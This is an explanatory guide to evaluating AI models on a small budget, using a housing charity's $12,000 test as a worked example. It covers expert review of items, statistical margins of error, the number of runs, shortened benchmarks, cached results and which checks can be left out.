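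Teams that test agents gain more from reusing a test, because their tasks cost more to check. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a set of 82 tasks selected from many benchmarks. Three leading models, each using two harnesses, attempted each candidate task 18 times in total, and the developers kept tasks with no more than six successes. An AI auditor and human reviewers then checked the tasks' quality.

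That review is essential, because filtering for difficulty selects broken tasks as well as hard ones. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) analyses 555 submissions that were not included in the benchmark. Agents had failed many of them, but reviewers rejected them for faults such as ambiguous instructions or bad grading. A team that can pay for only a few reviews should start with the tasks that no agent passes.

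Harbor-Index won't suit every claim either. With 82 tasks, its margin of error is about ±10 points. Its developers also chose tasks that leading models usually fail, so a low score doesn't show how often an agent fails at ordinary work.

### Spending the $12,000

If no existing test fits, the charity has to check its own. The budget below is illustrative and uses assumed prices. An expert charges $80 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each item, answering it before looking at the key, so each review costs $20. This takes longer than the five-minute reading assumed earlier, but the expert is less likely to accept a wrong key. Reviewing all 300 items twice would cost the whole $12,000, leaving no money to run a model on the test.

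In a cheaper plan, a language model first audits all 300 items and flags the 60 most suspicious. The charity draws another 60 at random from the remaining 240 and mixes the two groups. Two experts review all 120 items for $4,800.

As with the sample suggested for SWE-Bench Pro, if the experts find no faults in the 60 randomly chosen items, the charity can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged items are faulty. Dividing three by the number of items checked approximates this limit (3/60 = 0.05), because if 5% of the items were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be 0.95^60, or about 5%.

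Five percent of 240 is 12 items, enough to move a score on the full test by up to 5 points. The charity therefore can't use the test to tell a 96% model from a 99% one, but it can compare models that are far apart. If one of the 60 randomly chosen items is faulty, the limit rises to about 8%, and if two are, to about 10%. The charity should then work out what caused the faults and look for the same cause elsewhere, such as other answers copied from the old leaflet. These figures assume that the two experts notice every fault in the items they read.

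The charity also sets aside $450 for runs, enough for 150 at $3 each, and this money can easily cover the model's audit too. Another $1,280 pays for 16 hours of documentation. The total so far is $6,530, which leaves $5,470.

That will pay for one of two further checks. A human baseline would cost $4,000, with five housing advisers each spending ten hours answering 200 of the items. A contamination test would cost $4,800. For this, the charity could write 60 new items, spending half an hour writing each one and having it reviewed twice.

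| Plan | Total cost | Claim it supports | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviews of every item | $12,000 | The items and answer key are sound | How any model performs |
| Partial review, runs and a human baseline | $10,530 | A model does better or worse than these advisers on these items | Whether later models have seen the answers |
| Partial review, runs and 60 new items | $11,330 | Having seen the published items hasn't raised a model's score by a large amount | Whether an adviser would do better |

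Neither extra check gives a precise answer. With only five advisers, the margin of error on their average score is about 10 points if their scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. For the contamination check, if a model scores about 80% on both the 300 old items and the 60 new ones, the margin of error on the difference is 11 points, so the check would miss a leak that added 5 points.

If the charity hasn't published its items yet, it should choose the baseline, because no model can have trained on them. It can also prepare for later leaks at no cost by keeping a random 60 of the 300 items private when it releases the rest. This raises the margin of error on the public score only from 4.5 to 5.1 points. Because the split is random, the two sets should be about equally hard, and the charity won't need an older model to correct for difficulty. A team whose whole test has been online for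 a year would do better to buy new items.

After paying for the baseline, the charity has $1,470 left. Rewriting a faulty item and having two experts review it again costs $80, so the charity could repair 18 items. If it finds more than 18 faulty items, it can delete the worst ones and report how many it deleted.

### How many runs to buy

The small team that wrote AI4Math, a set of 105 university-level mathematics problems in Spanish, measured how much its results changed between runs. Rankings from a single run were unstable. Averaging two runs removed most of the changes in rank, and a third run mainly narrowed the error bars a little. The comparisons the team had chosen in advance gave the same result even when some ranks changed. The team advises others to run a small pilot and use its results to choose the number of runs.

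Excluding salaries, the team spent about $2,040, of which $1,750 was prize money for a hackathon to create the problems and $290 went mostly on running models. The team estimates that three full-time people could repeat the project in three to four months. At 160 hours a month each and $80 an hour, their work would cost $115,000 to $154,000. Many cheap benchmarks probably depend on similar amounts of work that their budgets leave out.

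Two runs won't be enough for every test. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) recommends five for mathematics, after finding that four of the top ten models still changed rank between three runs and five. Going from five to ten made little difference. Its rankings had an additional reason to change, because its runs used different versions of each question, whereas the Spanish team repeated the same questions. The confidence intervals from three versions were also about twice as wide as those from five. This isn't strong evidence for five, because the usual small-sample formula gives the same ratio even when the scores are equally scattered.

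*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) proposes a rule that works for any test. The evaluator decides how large an error is acceptable, keeps the set-up fixed, and adds runs in batches until the average is precise enough. The number of runs needed varies by benchmark, so it makes little sense to copy another team's. DeepSeek, for example, reported results for its R1 model from 64 runs without a clear reason for choosing 64. The charity can try four runs for $12. On an agent benchmark that costs $1,600 a run, the same pilot could use up more than half the charity's budget.

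A team that can't afford many items or runs can still use its test to reject bad models. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight versions of open models on a small set of prompts, then repeatedly resampled the prompts and reranked the models. The worst model kept its place in 99% of the new rankings and the second worst in 86%. The top two kept theirs in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. A council choosing among ten models could drop the clear failures after one run and spend the rest of its money on comparing the others.

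### Running fewer items

Evaluators can also save money by running only part of a benchmark. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated models' full scores to within about 2 percentage points on average. They used stored results for 395 models and an item response model, like the one Ai2 used, to describe each question by its difficulty and the abilities needed to answer it. They then grouped similar questions and picked one from the middle of each group to represent the others.

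The estimate for a new model combines two numbers:

estimate = λ Σ wᵢyᵢ + (1 − λ)P

Here yᵢ is 1 if the model gets chosen question i right and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the share of the benchmark's questions in that question's group. P is the score on the full benchmark that the item response model predicts from the same answers. The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when P seems less trustworthy. For example, if three groups hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the questions and a model gets only the first two chosen questions right, the sum is 0.8. With P = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, the estimated score is 75%.

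A wrong answer key distorts the score more on a shorter test. Each of the 100 MMLU questions represents 140 questions from the full test on average, so one faulty question can shift the score by about a point. But the shorter test is much cheaper to check. At $20 a review, reviewing each question twice would cost $4,000 for the 100 questions and $560,000 for all 14,000.

The method works less well on models that are better than those it learned from. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating scores on 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the old ones, tinyBenchmarks had an average error of 2.1 points with 100 items, compared with 3.3 for averaging the score on 100 random items.

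They then trained the methods on only the weaker half of the models and tested them on the strongest 30%. The error of the tinyBenchmarks method rose to 3.4 points, slightly worse than the 3.1 for random items. The error of the method that had been best on similar models rose from 2.0 to 11.8 points. These methods use earlier models' results to estimate how success on some questions predicts success on the rest, and this pattern can change when models improve.

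Maia Polo and colleagues found that their method still worked on newer models. The results are compatible, since a newer model isn't necessarily better than all the earlier ones. The researchers also warned that a rapid rise in models' ability could cause errors, and recommended updating the chosen questions using results from more recent models.

Zhang and colleagues say that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, but their results support this only for stronger models. For those models, 100 random items gave an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the best method with 50 items. For similar models, random sampling with 100 items had an error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the best method with 50. An evaluator testing a new leading model should therefore use a random sample, while a developer comparing many versions of one model during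 training can save more with a carefully chosen subset.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) improved on earlier ways of choosing such a subset. Its software selects questions that each predict the total score well but overlap little with one another. Using 5% of the questions and results from 30 earlier models, it made smaller errors than earlier methods. It performed poorly when it had results from very few models, which is all a new benchmark would have.

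### Keeping the ranking, losing the construct

The savings are larger if an evaluator needs only the models' ranking. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers cut the computing for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. They turned this into a procedure that tests every model with little computing and uses more only on the best ones.

The saving on agent benchmarks is much smaller, a factor of 2 to 3.5. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes the filter behind this saving, which keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which cuts the cost of running a benchmark by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. Many agent benchmarks start with only dozens of tasks, so there is less to cut, and each remaining task still needs a full attempt with many steps.

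In the paper's tests on unfamiliar scaffolds, the best task-selection method for each benchmark still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but predictions of their scores were much less reliable. The paper therefore advises against using the filter for claims about an agent's absolute performance. It also advises against using it when fewer than 10% of tasks fall in the middle range, as in SciCode, a scientific programming test where only four of 65 tasks do.

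Setting up the filter also requires results from five to ten agents on the full benchmark. A typical full run on Online Mind2Web costs $276, so ten cost $2,760. The filter then saves about $189 a run, so a team that paid for those ten runs only to set up the filter would need 15 more to recover the cost. A team can skip this expense if a leaderboard has already published the results for each task.

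A subset that ranks past models correctly may leave out part of what the test was supposed to measure. Suppose 40 of the charity's 300 items omit a fact that an adviser would ask about, and every earlier model fails them. The filter removes all 40 because they don't help rank those models. A new model that asks for the missing facts would gain 13 points on the full test and none on the short one. Yet those 40 items may matter most to tenants, who often don't know which facts are relevant.

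The charity shouldn't shorten its test anyway. It has no results from earlier models to learn from, and a full run costs $3.

### Using results that already exist

Stored answers can replace some runs. A council that wants to compare a new chatbot with an older model on an existing benchmark needs to run only the chatbot if somebody has published the older model's answers and settings. Collections such as Every Eval Ever make these records easier to find.

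Records of earlier models' answers are often patchy because different evaluators use different items, and many prediction methods need those models to have answered the same items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a method that can also learn from models that answered different items, with a proof that it needs no more new answers than methods limited to matching records. This could make old records more useful to small teams, but a predicted score is still a weaker basis for a decision than a score from a $3 run.

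### A benchmark built to be cheap

GardenBench shows how much a team can save at the design stage. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues divided their short tests into 11 groups, such as identifying birds, decoding words and counting the clothes in a photo of a closet. They took some of the pictures themselves. Software checks whether each answer exactly matches the expected text, so they don't pay for grading by experts or another model. They keep the items private to prevent contamination, and they run the most expensive models less often.

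A round costs less than $50, but daily rounds at $50 each would cost $18,250 a year, more than the charity's whole budget. A team that doesn't want to track day-to-day changes can save most of that money by running such a test only when a new model comes out.

Exact matching also gives zero to a model that identifies the bird correctly but adds an explanation. Anthropic's models often did this, which may partly explain why they scored below rivals that cost about the same. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also wanted to test whether models follow instructions, but a combined score doesn't show whether a model misidentified the bird or ignored the required format. The charity could use the same cheap grading and separately count the answers that failed only because of their format.

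Cheap tests still need careful records. The GardenBench paper gives the number of tests as 105 in one place and 102 in another, and the numbers in its table add up to 107. The items are private, so readers can't count them.

### What a team can leave out

Some checks are cheap enough to do on any budget. In a few days, the charity can write down its definition, run the grader on empty answers and on correct ones, read fifty of a model's responses and save the result for every item. Whether to pay for the more expensive steps depends on how people will use the scores.

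| Step left out | Acceptable when | Not acceptable when | What to tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of every item | Comparing models that are far apart | Claiming that a model is almost never wrong | How many items experts read, how they chose them and how many were faulty |
| Human baseline | Comparing models with each other | Claiming that a model matches an adviser | That no people took the test |
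| Contamination check | The items have never been public or passed through a model provider | The items were online before the model's training ended | When and where the items appeared |
| Repeated runs | Rejecting clearly weak models | Choosing between two close ones | The number of runs and the margin of error |
| The full set of items | Ranking models similar to earlier ones | Reporting an absolute score or covering rare cases | How the team chose the subset, and from which models' results |
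| Study of real advice | Research | Deciding whether tenants should rely on a chatbot | That nobody has checked whether scores predict good advice |

Disclosing a gap in validation doesn't make an unsuitable use acceptable. Even if the charity reports that it never studied real advice, a council that relies on the score alone is taking a risk with its tenants' homes.

Sarkar recommends publishing how stable the ranking is, the raw answers from each run and the date of the measurement. The charity can do all three within its 16 hours of documentation. The date and the raw answers matter because, within ten weeks, providers withdrew four of the eight model services Sarkar tested. Nobody can now repeat that study as designed, so anyone who wants to check its results has to use the saved answers.
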